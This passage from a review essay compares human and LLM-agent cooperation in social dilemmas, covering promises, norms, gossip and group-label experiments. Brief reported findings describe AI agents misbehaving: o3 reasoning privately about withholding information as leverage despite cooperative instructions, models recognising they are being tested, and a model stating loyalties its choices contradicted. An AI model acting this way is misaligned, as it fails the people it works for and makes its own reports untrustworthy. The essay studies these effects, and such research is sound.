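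Most of the 15 models tested, which are now old, never kept the resource going for the full 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of runs. When the four most successful models could no longer talk to each other, overuse rose by 22%.

GPT-4-turbo classed 54% of the agents' messages as negotiation, 45% as information, and 1% as excuses and punishment. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit that would preserve the fish stock. They seem to have been settling on a joint strategy more than reminding each other of a norm, although some may have appealed to fairness to persuade the others. Even an agent that cared only about its own catch had a reason to preserve the stock.

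Piatti and colleagues also tried universalization, the idea from moral philosophy that you should judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. It extended the resource's life by four months on average. But in the text they added, the researchers told the agents how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink, instead of asking them what would happen if everybody acted as they did. An agent that was bad at arithmetic would benefit from this information whether or not it cared about the others.

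Later work suggests that the number mattered more than the moral idea. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the added text, while smaller ones failed without it. Van Erven et al. (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that older models gained a lot from explicit limits and that newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

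### Expectations that agents write down

For a language model, bringing a norm to mind means at least that some text makes a learned pattern of behavior more likely. The model can continue that pattern without estimating what the other agents will do or think. This alone does not meet Bicchieri's definition of following a norm, which requires the model's behavior to change when its expectations about them change.

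Many researchers have nevertheless inferred norms from behavior. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that formed norms through dialogue alone, including metanorms, or rules about punishing those who fail to punish. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) object that agents could converge on the same behavior through imitation or self-interest, and they tried to measure expectations separately.

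In one experiment, 12 agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. The researchers ran it with GPT-4o-mini and three small open models. Each agent had 10 tokens a round and got back 0.4 tokens for each one it contributed. After every round, the researchers privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable, then showed the agent its answers before its next choice.

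Asking these questions raised contributions in all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens. Without the questions, discussion raised contributions by 2.3 tokens in GPT-4o-mini, 1.7 in Llama, 0.7 in Mistral and 0.4 in Qwen, though the Qwen increase was too small to be reliable. When agents were answering the questions, adding discussion did not reliably increase contributions in any model, and in Mistral contributions fell by about one token.

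This could mean that both methods make the agents think about a shared standard, or that both introduce a number just before the agent chooses its contribution. Agents did tend to move their contributions toward the amount they had called acceptable, except for GPT-4o-mini, which often didn't answer when asked for that amount. Showing agents a number unrelated to anyone's expectations would help distinguish the two explanations.

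It is also hard to say that the norm arose by itself, because the instructions told agents they could adjust to what the group seemed to expect. The question about what was acceptable asked for the agent's own view, whereas Bicchieri's normative expectation is a belief about what other people think. Muralidharan and colleagues caution that the answers are not direct evidence of what the models represent internally.

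Discussion had a clearer effect on agreement. By the last rounds, agents agreed with a proposal in 98% of their messages and recommended keeping contributions unchanged in 95%. Agents that talked also gave much more similar answers about what was typical and what was acceptable. This kind of talk stabilizes contributions at whatever level the group has reached, even if that level is low.

### Gossip

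Bicchieri's definition allows for people who follow a norm only because others might punish them. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether gossip could provide that threat. In each round of their game, a donor decided whether to pay a cost *c* to give another agent a larger benefit *b*. Agents then swapped roles and changed partners, and no pair met twice, so a recipient could not repay a donor. In one version, the recipient sent every agent a message about the donor's decision, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

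Suppose agents help only those who have never refused to help. A donor who gives up *c* points now can expect to receive *b* points in the next round. If a point in the next round is worth γ points now, helping is worthwhile when γ*b* is at least *c*. Without gossip, nobody else learns of a refusal, so a donor gains nothing by helping. The same is true if the last round is known, as in Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, because agents have no reason to help in the last round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

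When the game had no known end, six of the eight models never helped without gossip, and the other two helped 8% and 36% of the time. With gossip, all eight helped between 60% and 100% of the time. In games with a known end, the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip. Some of the ordinary chat models kept helping. The reasoning models also helped less when the researchers lowered the value of future points.

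The reasoning models therefore seem to have responded mainly to the value of a good reputation. The agents were instructed to pursue their own long-term interest, so a model that followed its instructions would do this. A person who helped because they accepted that others were right to expect it would still have a reason to help in the last round. The chat models that kept helping look more like such a person, but they may only have been helping out of habit, and some of them helped even when nobody could gossip.

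The wording of the gossip mattered too. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents that 1 was good. Even then, several models did worse than they had with words. A sentence that calls a refusal selfish both describes what happened and expresses disapproval, which a model can recognise from its training text. This is probably the clearest case so far of language helping agents in a way that a bare signal does not, though an agent can use the disapproval just to predict who will refuse to help it later.

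### Norms that agents have to learn

Any model trained on human writing is familiar with fairness and helping, so experiments that rely on these norms can't show whether agents can learn a group's own rules. Bicchieri says that people learn the norms of a new society by watching others and by trial and error. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents can learn the unfamiliar norms of a community. Current models learned from their own violations but not from watching other agents obey or break the rules, and training hardly improved their ability to learn from others.

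*Reading the Room* (2026) found a related problem in agents that joined a debating community with a hidden norm. Newcomers could see the other agents' answers only if they followed the norm, so they had a strong incentive to learn it. They learned it only with an explicit framework for reasoning about norms, and they still copied what others did without working out whether it was required, even when the researchers penalized them for copying unnecessary behavior.

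An agent that can't tell a rule from a habit can't form Bicchieri's normative expectation, because it doesn't know which common behaviors others think it should follow. Conversation may partly make up for this, since agents can state the rule to each other. If these results hold for newer models, talk should work best when it refers to norms common in human writing, and agents will need to be told explicitly about any norm specific to their group.

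## Group identity and favouring one's own side

The fourth and last explanation is group identity. If talking makes people see themselves as members of a group, and therefore care about it, they might cooperate without making a promise or following a rule.

Chen and Li (2008) give the common definition of social identity as the sense of self that a person gets from the groups they see themselves as belonging to. Suppose you can keep $6 or give it up so that six other people get $2 each. They gain $12 in total, so you will give up the money if you value a dollar of theirs at more than 50 cents of your own. If a conversation with those six people raises that value from 20 cents to 60, you will give up the money for them, but not for six outsiders whose dollars you still value at 20 cents.

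Identity could also work by making people trust the other members more. Trust alone isn't enough to explain cooperation in the $6 game, because you are better off keeping the money whatever the others do. De Cremer and Van Vugt (1999), in *Social identification effects in social dilemmas*, ran three experiments to tell the two possibilities apart.

People can help their own group for reasons other than identity. You may expect other members to return the favour, which is reciprocity. Or you may be following a group norm, because you believe that members look after each other and that they think they ought to. Help based on reciprocity should stop when nobody can repay you, and help based on a norm should weaken when you see members ignoring the norm. Help based on concern for the group itself should continue in both cases.

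### Groups made from nothing

The psychologist Henri Tajfel introduced the standard test, the minimal group experiment, in 1970. Experimenters sort people into groups at random but tell them that the sorting depends on something trivial, such as which of two abstract painters they prefer. Without meeting the other members, each person then divides rewards between two people, one from each group, knowing only their group names and code numbers. People tend to give more to the person from their own group.

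Researchers disagree about why people favour their own group. Bicchieri notes that Tajfel first attributed it to a general norm of treating one's own group better, and later to people's wish to see their group, and so themselves, in a good light. In 1999, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues instead found support for reciprocity, with people favouring insiders because they expected insiders to favour them. *A stranger in a strange land* (Charness, Di Bartolomeo and Papa, 2024) cites a 2014 experiment by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner in which people favoured a fellow member less if that person didn't know they shared a group. People who simply cared more about fellow members would have had no reason to favour that person less.

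An arbitrary label also increases cooperation less than a conversation does. *Encouraging cooperation* reports that minimal groups can create solidarity in a prisoner's dilemma, but that the effect is relatively weak. Discussion might create a much stronger group identity than a label, so the important experiments are those in which people talk.

### Splitting the benefit from the conversation

John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes published the main experiment in 1988. *Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989), which all three helped to write, describes it. Fourteen strangers drew poker chips to form two groups of seven, which went to separate rooms. Each person received a note worth $6 and decided in private whether to keep it or give it away. If they gave it away, six other people received $2 each. If everybody gave, everybody finished with $12, but each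 person was $6 better off keeping the note, whatever the others did.

The experimenters told some groups that the six beneficiaries were the others in their own room. They told the rest that the money would go to people in the other room, and that any money they received would come from there too. Half of the groups could discuss the choice for up to ten minutes. Then, three minutes before the decision, the experimenters told half of the groups that the beneficiaries had changed. These are the shares of people who gave the money away, with 56 people behind each figure:

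| Who people first thought would benefit | Who would actually benefit | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own room | Own room | 38% | 79% |
| Own room | Other room | 30% | 59% |
| Other room | Own room | 45% | 32% |
| Other room | Other room | 20% | 30% |

Talking doubled giving when people thought throughout that the money was for their own room, but made little difference when they thought throughout that it was for the other room. Caporael and colleagues argue that this rules out conscience as the explanation. If discussion reminded people of a general duty to help others, they should also have helped the strangers in the other room, since only a poker chip decided who was in which group. They conclude that discussion makes people favour their own group, as Tajfel's labels did, but more strongly.

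A related experiment also gave evidence that people weren't giving for personal gain. Nine people could each receive a $10 bonus, and five of them, drawn by lot, held $5 that they could give up. Each of the five got the bonus only if the other four gave, so their own gift didn't affect whether they received it. Only 28% gave without discussion, but 24 out of 25 gave after it.

Another result from Caporael and colleagues is weaker evidence for group identity. Five people who could not talk each chose whether to keep $5 or give it up. If all five gave, each received $10; otherwise, those who gave got nothing and the rest kept their $5. Giving was in everyone's interest if the others gave, yet only 64% gave and none of the five groups succeeded. The researchers suggest that people lacked the trust they needed because they had no group identity. But this game is a stag hunt, and doubt about whether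 strangers will give is enough to explain the failure. Giving is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all four others will give, so each must be about 84% likely to do so.

### Loyalty or promises

Bicchieri rejects the inference from these results to group identity. In Bicchieri's view, norms apply to particular situations, so the failure to help the other room is evidence only against a general norm of helping. When people discuss giving to one another, they exchange promises, which brings to mind a norm of keeping them. Bicchieri notes that 59% of people who had talked about helping their own room still gave after learning that the money would go to the other room, compared with 30% of those who had not talked. Loyalty to one's own room can't explain that difference, but a norm might, if people keep following it once they have started.

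The identity explanation fits the results of the reverse switch even less well. Some groups talked for ten minutes thinking the money would go to the next room, then learned that it would stay in their own. If conversation makes people care about those they talk to, these groups should have given generously. Only 32% of their members did, compared with 45% of people who had not talked. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the large increase the explanation predicts.

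Promises could explain the results of both switches. People who think the money will stay in the room can agree to give it to one another. People who think it will go next door can't make that deal, because those who could repay them are in the other room. If they then learn that the money will stay, they have no promises to keep. People who did make promises may still feel partly bound by them after learning that the money will go next door. Giving fell from 79% to 59% after that switch, as one would expect if some people felt bound only to those they had promised.

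Recordings of the discussions support this reading. Dawes lent the tapes to Bicchieri, whose student Colleen Baker analyzed them. Groups often committed to giving when their own members would benefit, and members generally trusted these commitments. When the money would go to the group in the other room, many groups decided that the people there would keep their own money, because they themselves would do the same in that position. Some wanted to ask the other group what it planned to do.

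Defenders of group identity can reply with Orbell and colleagues' second experiment, the one with unanimous promises. This time all fourteen people talked together before the experimenters split them into two groups. Each person could keep $5, give $2 to each of the six others in their new group, or give $3 to each of the seven people in the other group. If everybody chose the last option, everybody got $21, so people promised one another to choose it. In more than half of the groups everyone promised, and those groups cooperated far more than the rest. Among the rest, cooperation did not clearly rise with the number of promises, although it should have if people simply feel bound by their word. Orbell and colleagues concluded that a unanimous promise works by creating a group.

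Bicchieri answers that people differ in how many others must promise before they will keep their own word. One person may need everybody to promise, while another may need only half. Groups with the same number of promises could therefore behave differently. This explains variation between groups, but not the absence of a trend, because each additional promise should satisfy a few more people and so raise cooperation on average. With a modest number of groups, though, the variation could easily hide such a trend.

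Identity and norms may also work together. Bicchieri accepts that seeing a situation as "us" against "them" can bring to mind a rule about looking after one's own, but thinks the rule is then what leads people to cooperate. One reason is that, according to the economist Richard Thaler, long-established groups often cooperate less than new ones, though their members should identify with them more. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland also found that discussion helped no more when cooperation did the group more good, which supports the same view.

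### Promises between red and blue

If promises affect behaviour in their own right, they should also do so between members of different groups. Charness and colleagues tested this with 384 students in Rome, randomly assigned to a red or a blue group. The students played Vanberg's game, in which half the dictators get a new recipient after the chat. Each dictator then chooses whether to give up some money to roll a die for the recipient.

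Dictators who had not spoken to their recipient rolled 50% of the time for someone of their own colour and 40% of the time for someone of the other colour. Guilt aversion doesn't explain this gap, since dictators thought both kinds of recipient were about equally hopeful. Chatting with the recipient raised the figures to 58% and 50%, so it helped both kinds of recipient about equally and left most of the gap in place.

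Without a mutual promise to roll, dictators rolled 39% of the time for insiders and 28% of the time for outsiders. When both players had promised to roll, the gap almost disappeared, with dictators rolling 69% of the time for insiders and 68% for outsiders.

People who exchange promises may be more cooperative to begin with, so Charness and colleagues also looked at dictators who had exchanged promises with one person but were then paired with a recipient who had not exchanged any. These dictators rolled 50% of the time for insiders and 30% for outsiders. Compared with these rates, a mutual promise with the recipient added 19 percentage points for insiders and 38 for outsiders. The difference between the two effects only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049).

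The motives for keeping promises to insiders and outsiders may differ too. Dictators kept 68% of their own promises to people outside their group, but rolled only 53% of the time for an outsider who had exchanged promises with another outsider. For insiders, both figures were 69%. Charness and colleagues infer that people keep promises to outsiders to honour their own word, and promises to insiders to avoid disappointing them. Each comparison with somebody else's promise rests on only 77 decisions. An insider's promise to another insider may also feel like a promise made on behalf of the whole group, in which case the motive would be closer to group identity than to guilt.

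A colour is a weak basis for identity, so Di Bartolomeo, Papa and Pelloni (2025), in *Beyond Colors*, repeated the experiment with Italian and non-Italian students. Talking alone neither reliably increased cooperation nor reduced favouritism. Mutual promises again increased cooperation and narrowed the gap between insiders and outsiders. In both experiments, promises between members of different groups weakened the boundary much more than talking alone did.

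### Giving language models a team

Many researchers have repeated the minimal group experiment with language models and found strong favouritism. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, asked whether the group label or the agents' experience caused it. The study covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

Eight agents were split into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The software kept a log of what each agent gave and received, with everyone's group marked. Each agent then made a series of one-time choices, some with its log in the prompt and some without.

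There were two versions of these choices. In the costless one, the agent split ten points between an insider and an outsider and could keep nothing, as in earlier studies of language models. In the costly one, it could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's. The label effect is the favouritism that appears when an agent with no log sees the group labels. The history effect is how much more appears when the agent also sees the log. These are the results for some of the models:

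| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

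In the costless version, the label alone led GPT-5.6 Terra to give nearly everything to the insider, so history could add almost nothing. When agents could keep points, the label effect shrank on every model that had shown a large one, and history mattered more. The wording of the costless task seems to have encouraged agents to act out their group membership. When Chen deleted the sentence telling GPT-4.1-mini that it would receive nothing either way, the share of choices that gave one side everything fell from more than half to a quarter.

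These figures probably overstate the change in favouritism, because an agent that gives away more points has more room to favour someone. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, while nearly all the models kept fewer than three once they had one. Suppose an agent gives three points to the insider and one to the outsider, then doubles both gifts after seeing its history. Its favouritism rises from two points to four, although its preference between them hasn't changed. This can't be the whole explanation, since some models with a history gave insiders every point they gave away.

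### What the agents had seen

A more decisive test was to replace the real logs with invented ones. In these histories, Chen controlled exactly what an agent had seen the groups do. The choices that followed were costly, and the agents saw the candidates' names but not their group labels. A negative number means that the agent gave more to the outsider:

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
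|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Agents that had seen everyone split evenly showed little or no favouritism. On all eighteen models, agents that had seen their own group favour the other side also favoured the other side. If the agents were attached to their own group, some favouritism towards it should have remained in both cases. Greater generosity can't explain the reversal either, because it would not change which side got more.

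In the last column, the groups generally favoured their own members, but the insider had always been stingy to the agent and the outsider had always been generous. Eleven of the OpenAI models sided with the outsider, while the four smallest, including GPT-4.1-mini, sided with the insider. Showing the group labels shifted some mid-sized models back toward the insider, so a label can affect a model's choice even when it conflicts with the person's record.

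Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed, use the label to extend that behaviour to strangers, and ignore the label when they know enough about an individual. Hiding the labels and giving the candidates new names removed almost all favouritism in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, because the agents could no longer connect the candidates with anything in the log. New names made little difference when the labels were visible.

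The agents may instead have been repaying how they were treated, rather than conforming. Each agent's log recorded only the exchanges it took part in, so it mostly showed how others had treated that agent. In the history where an agent's own group favoured the other side, that group had also given the agent less, so an agent that simply repaid good treatment would also favour the other side. Favouritism toward labelled strangers, which appeared on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models after the real rounds, is better evidence for Chen's account because those strangers had given the agent nothing, though the agent might still be repaying the group as a whole. To separate copying from repayment, an experimenter could show agents how other pairs had behaved while keeping the agents' own treatment the same.

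Neither explanation requires group identity, and one of Chen's results makes identity look even less likely. After Chen moved agents to a different group, agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured a stranger from the new group over one from the old. Agents on three of these models still said they belonged to the old group, even though they allocated points according to the new label. A model's statements about its loyalties are therefore poor evidence of how it will act.

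Three of the most recent models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split points evenly from the start, so none of them favoured its own group during the ten real rounds. But the tests with invented histories show that Astra and Sonnet could learn to do so. Astra split points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after the real rounds, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading that each group had favoured itself. Its even splitting had been self-sustaining, because agents that always split evenly see only even splits. Opus copied generosity toward the other group much more readily than favouritism toward its own.

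The evidence against identity has limits. A label with no history still produced some favouritism when the giver had to give something up, up to 4.4 points on GPT-5.4. On some smaller models, rewriting the prompt as plain prose removed the history effect, so Chen makes the strong claim only for the nine stronger OpenAI models. Chen also didn't give people the same invented histories. People might turn against their own side too if they saw it favour the other, so the results don't establish that human favouritism works differently.

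### Labels that divide a team

A group label can reduce cooperation even when all the agents want the same thing. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models into two games. The whole team succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained from supporting a model of its own family. In one game, the agents voted each round until at least 75% chose the same leader. In the other, they voted to remove members one at a time until only a few remained. Each agent sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice.

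Some teams got no information about which model each agent was, while others saw the true family names. A third set saw shuffled names, so a Qwen model might be told it was a Gemma. The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes, and scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

Without labels, the scores were between 0.02 and 0.08. With true labels, they were between 0.24 and 0.53 in the leader game and between 0.55 and 0.76 in the removal game. When the names were shuffled, the teams still divided, mostly by false label rather than by the models' real families. Colour labels such as teal and coral also divided the teams, so the agents were not just reacting to the reputation of a model's name.

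Teams with true labels took 30% more rounds on average to decide and generated 55% more tokens. They succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% without labels. In both games, the drop in success was greater with twelve agents than with nine.

Part of the explanation may be that the agents were looking for a way to coordinate. If they have no better reason to choose one leader over another, they can use a rule like "vote for a Qwen", but in a team with several model families, each family can have its own rival rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agents still divided when one family was larger than the others, even though they could have all settled on that family. Del Giudice and colleagues also found that, when labels were visible, a model assigned a higher probability to copying a vote from an agent with its own label.

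Two features of the voting games may reconcile this result with Chen's finding that a label does little by itself. Agents gave up nothing by siding with their own label, much as in Chen's task where they had nothing to give up, and there the label effect was large. They also talked over many rounds, so if Chen is right about conformity, a slight early preference could have grown as later votes followed it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so testing this would require changing the voting games, either by making agents give something up to side with their own label or by starting with an invented history of agents voting across family lines.

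Calling favouritism "costless" is also misleading for a divided team, because although no agent lost points by favouring its own label, the whole team was more likely to fail. Designers may therefore need to worry about labels even when the agents have no conflict of interest. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents but leaving them visible to the software that assigns the work. This is easy to do, and it removed the factions in their experiments.

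### When the other group is human

It would be especially worrying if AI agents favoured other AIs over people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran a minimal group experiment with 64 agents in two groups. Each agent chose among 13 ways of dividing points between two recipients, in which more for one always meant less for the other. When all the participants were agents, they favoured their own group. When the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human, they divided the points roughly evenly.

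But the favouritism could return when agents were unsure whether the others were really human. Wang and colleagues propose that models absorb from human writing both a general habit of favouring their own side and a separate norm of treating people fairly, which takes effect only when the models believe they are dealing with people. The agents' choices fit this proposal but don't show that there are two mechanisms, because the word "human" may simply have made the models more cautious about unequal divisions.

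As in the task where Chen found the largest label effects, the agents in this experiment could not keep any points. The newest models showed no label effect in that task, so a current agent might not favour other AI agents over people merely because a prompt divides them into groups. The danger may instead come from what an agent has seen other agents do. Astra and Sonnet treated everyone equally at first, but took sides after reading Chen's invented histories of groups that did so. An agent that has seen other agents favour one another over people might also start to take sides, even if it has no doubt about who is human, but neither experiment tested this.

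## Whether cooperation in a model has the same cause as in a person

When models cooperate more after exchanging messages, they show the same effect as people, but the cause may be different. Psychologists and economists developed their explanations for people, and a model may cooperate through a mechanism they never had to consider.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gives an example from outside social dilemmas. Pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents made decisions involving risk, and each agent moved toward its partner's preferred level of risk, as people do. But measuring only whether they compromised would not have revealed three differences: the agents gave their partner's preferences less weight than people did, compromised more when it raised their own rewards, and didn't develop the give and take of human pairs.

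Comparing agents that can talk with agents that can't rules out causes that work equally in both groups, but not causes that the messages introduce. A message might bring out generosity that a model learned in training, help it recognise a textbook game, or come with extra instructions. It might also change the model's next choice regardless of its content.

### Generosity learned in training

Models differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies. In the same prisoner's dilemma, with the same prompt and meaningless labels for the two actions, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Anthropic's models all fell between 69% and 72%, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%.

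The game was the same, so these differences must come from the models, most likely from how each company trains them. A model that already cooperates 70% of the time also has less room to improve after talking than one that almost never cooperates. The size of talking's effect in an experiment may therefore depend heavily on which models the researchers chose.

Talk could also bring out a trained habit. A polite exchange resembles the conversations in which developers teach models to be helpful, so a model may become more accommodating after one. This would look like following a norm, but it wouldn't involve the expectations that Bicchieri's definition requires.

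### Recognising the game

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, and models have been trained on many of them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits research on societies of language models, and its September 2026 version covers 576 studies. The auditors gave six recent models the instructions from these studies and asked what each simulation was for. The models were right in 65% of cases overall and in about 84% of those involving strategic games and social dilemmas. In an earlier, smaller review, older models were right in 51% of cases, so the problem of models recognizing an experiment's purpose may be growing as they improve.

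A model that can name an experiment when asked doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when it plays, but one of the audit's reproductions suggests that this knowledge can affect the results. The original experiment tested a theory that friendships settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", and told agents exactly who was friends with whom. About 61% of the resulting relationships fitted the theory. The figure fell to 34% when the auditors made agents work out the friendships from conversation and hid the purpose of the experiment better.

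The names of the choices can also affect how often a model cooperates. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had older open models play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without messages. Three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round when they had to answer immediately. They still almost always cooperated when the researchers removed the game's name and changed the payoff sizes. But when the researchers renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. In six newly generated dilemmas with the same neutral labels, it was between 0% and 39%.

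A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, cooperated only 2% of the time in the named game but 51% when the same payoffs came as an unnamed task. It seems to have learned that defection is the textbook answer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found a component of the model's internal activity that controlled its choice. By changing that component's value at a single layer, they could move the probability of cooperation from zero to about 93%. They report that the model already had a tendency to cooperate before it was trained to follow instructions, so later training may adjust that tendency without creating it.

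Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's result suggests a problem for experiments with messages, though they didn't test messages themselves. If the word "cooperate" has the same effect in a partner's message as it has on a label, then "let's cooperate" could raise cooperation without changing what the model expects its partner to do. Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt gives some reason to doubt this, because "stag" worked better there than "cooperate". A proper test would give the actions neutral names and let agents discuss them only by those names.

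Disguising an experiment can also show how much of a result depends on the model recognising it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compared classic psychology experiments with altered versions. In the minimal group experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120B favoured its own group in both versions, but by roughly 40% less in the altered one. Recognition may therefore explain part of the favouritism, but not all.

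Refusals make even this comparison uncertain. In one version of the task, the model refused to divide anything in 24% of cases when it had no assigned personality, and in about 2% when it had one. The favouritism score excludes these refusals, so a difference between two conditions may reflect which requests the model refused as well as how it treated the groups.

### What the prompt asks for

A prompt can produce the behaviour that an experiment is supposed to discover. *The PIMMUR Principles* used models as judges, and they found unnecessary steering in 50.6% of the instructions they examined. That figure is rough, since the judges agreed only moderately with people who rated a sample. The paper also tested a simulation of fake news in which the original prompt told agents to favour information that matched their existing beliefs. Deleting that instruction cut the share of agents who believed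 the story from 56% to 33%.

The auditors repeated five published experiments under stricter conditions. The reported effect shrank or disappeared in four of them, and the main pattern held in the fifth, which studied how networks of friends grow. None of the five tested whether talk increases cooperation, so the audit is a reason to check the experiments that did, not evidence that their results are false.

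Instructions about character can have an especially large effect on a model's behaviour. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025), chatbots from late 2023 played trust games, and telling a chatbot to be selfish or unselfish changed its behaviour more than switching to another chatbot or another version of the game did. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) found that in some one-shot games, the personalities assigned to GPT-4o agents mattered far more than whether the agents could talk.

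Agents don't always cooperate, even when they are told to and can talk freely. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten agents running the same model to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent had different information and needed pieces held by others to complete its tasks. Asking for and sending information was free, and senders kept what they sent. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, sent and submitted. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%.

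To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the program's total, so it could evidently do the rest of the job. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them and submit its tasks, o3 reached 15%. In its private reasoning, o3 often wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, although nobody had mentioned bargaining.

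The method may exaggerate how unwilling some models were. o3-mini answered about 95% of requests when it handled everything itself, but its total fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. Automating part of the work should not have lowered the total so much for a model that was willing to help. The software requested every missing piece in every round, and perhaps the model had trouble with so many requests.

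A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output. Telling it to send whatever others asked for raised output by 83% without changing any payoffs, so some of the failure may have come from how o3 interpreted its goal. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Still, the experiment shows that a low cooperation rate needs explaining as much as a high one does, because it can come from bargaining, incompetence or misunderstanding the task.

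### Text that steadies the next action

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) make the most detailed attempt to explain the effect of talk. They used four small open models (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, snowdrift and harmony. In snowdrift, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In harmony, cooperating is best whatever the partner does.

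The researchers presented each game in six ways, for example as a dispute between companies or a decision between friends. For every combination of model, game and presentation, 100 pairs played ten rounds with messages and 100 played ten rounds without, making 19,200 pairs in all. In the pairs with messages, each agent sent one short sentence before each choice.

Lorè and colleagues mainly measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Averaged over all 96 combinations, agents switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages reliably reduced switching in 71 combinations and increased it in five, all of which presented the players as friends or colleagues.

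Without messages, Qwen switched actions 94% of the time and Granite 92%. An agent that cooperated at random with probability *p* each round would switch with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. Most of the Qwen and Granite agents alternated in every round, even in harmony, where alternating only loses points. They weren't responding to each other's moves either. Two tit-for-tat players who start with the same action never switch, but many of these pairs switched back and forth together. The models may have been avoiding the letter they had just written, but Lorè and colleagues didn't test this by varying how the earlier rounds appeared.

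Messages also raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, from 59% to 82%. Part of that gain came from ending the alternation, because an agent that alternates cooperates half the time. Qwen's cooperation rose from 44% to 91% and Granite's from 48% to 76%, while Falcon and Gemma, which had alternated much less, gained only about ten points each.

But steadier play can't be the whole explanation. If agents had stopped alternating and stuck with one action at random, they would still have cooperated about half the time, but most settled on cooperation. The content of the messages could have led them to do so, but the researchers always called the cooperative action A, listed it first and never swapped the labels. Messages increased the choice of A by 18 to 23 points in all four games, although the incentives to choose it were very different. A mild preference for the first option, hidden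 until the alternation stopped, could produce much the same pattern.

### Changing the message and keeping the rest

Lorè and colleagues then replayed decisions from pairs that had talked. They kept the earlier rounds fixed and changed only the text just before the choice. They measured the probability the model assigned to each action and used it to calculate the agent's expected rate of switching. The table shows how many percentage points each text reduced that rate by, compared with no text. A negative number means more switching.

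| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Meaningless text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
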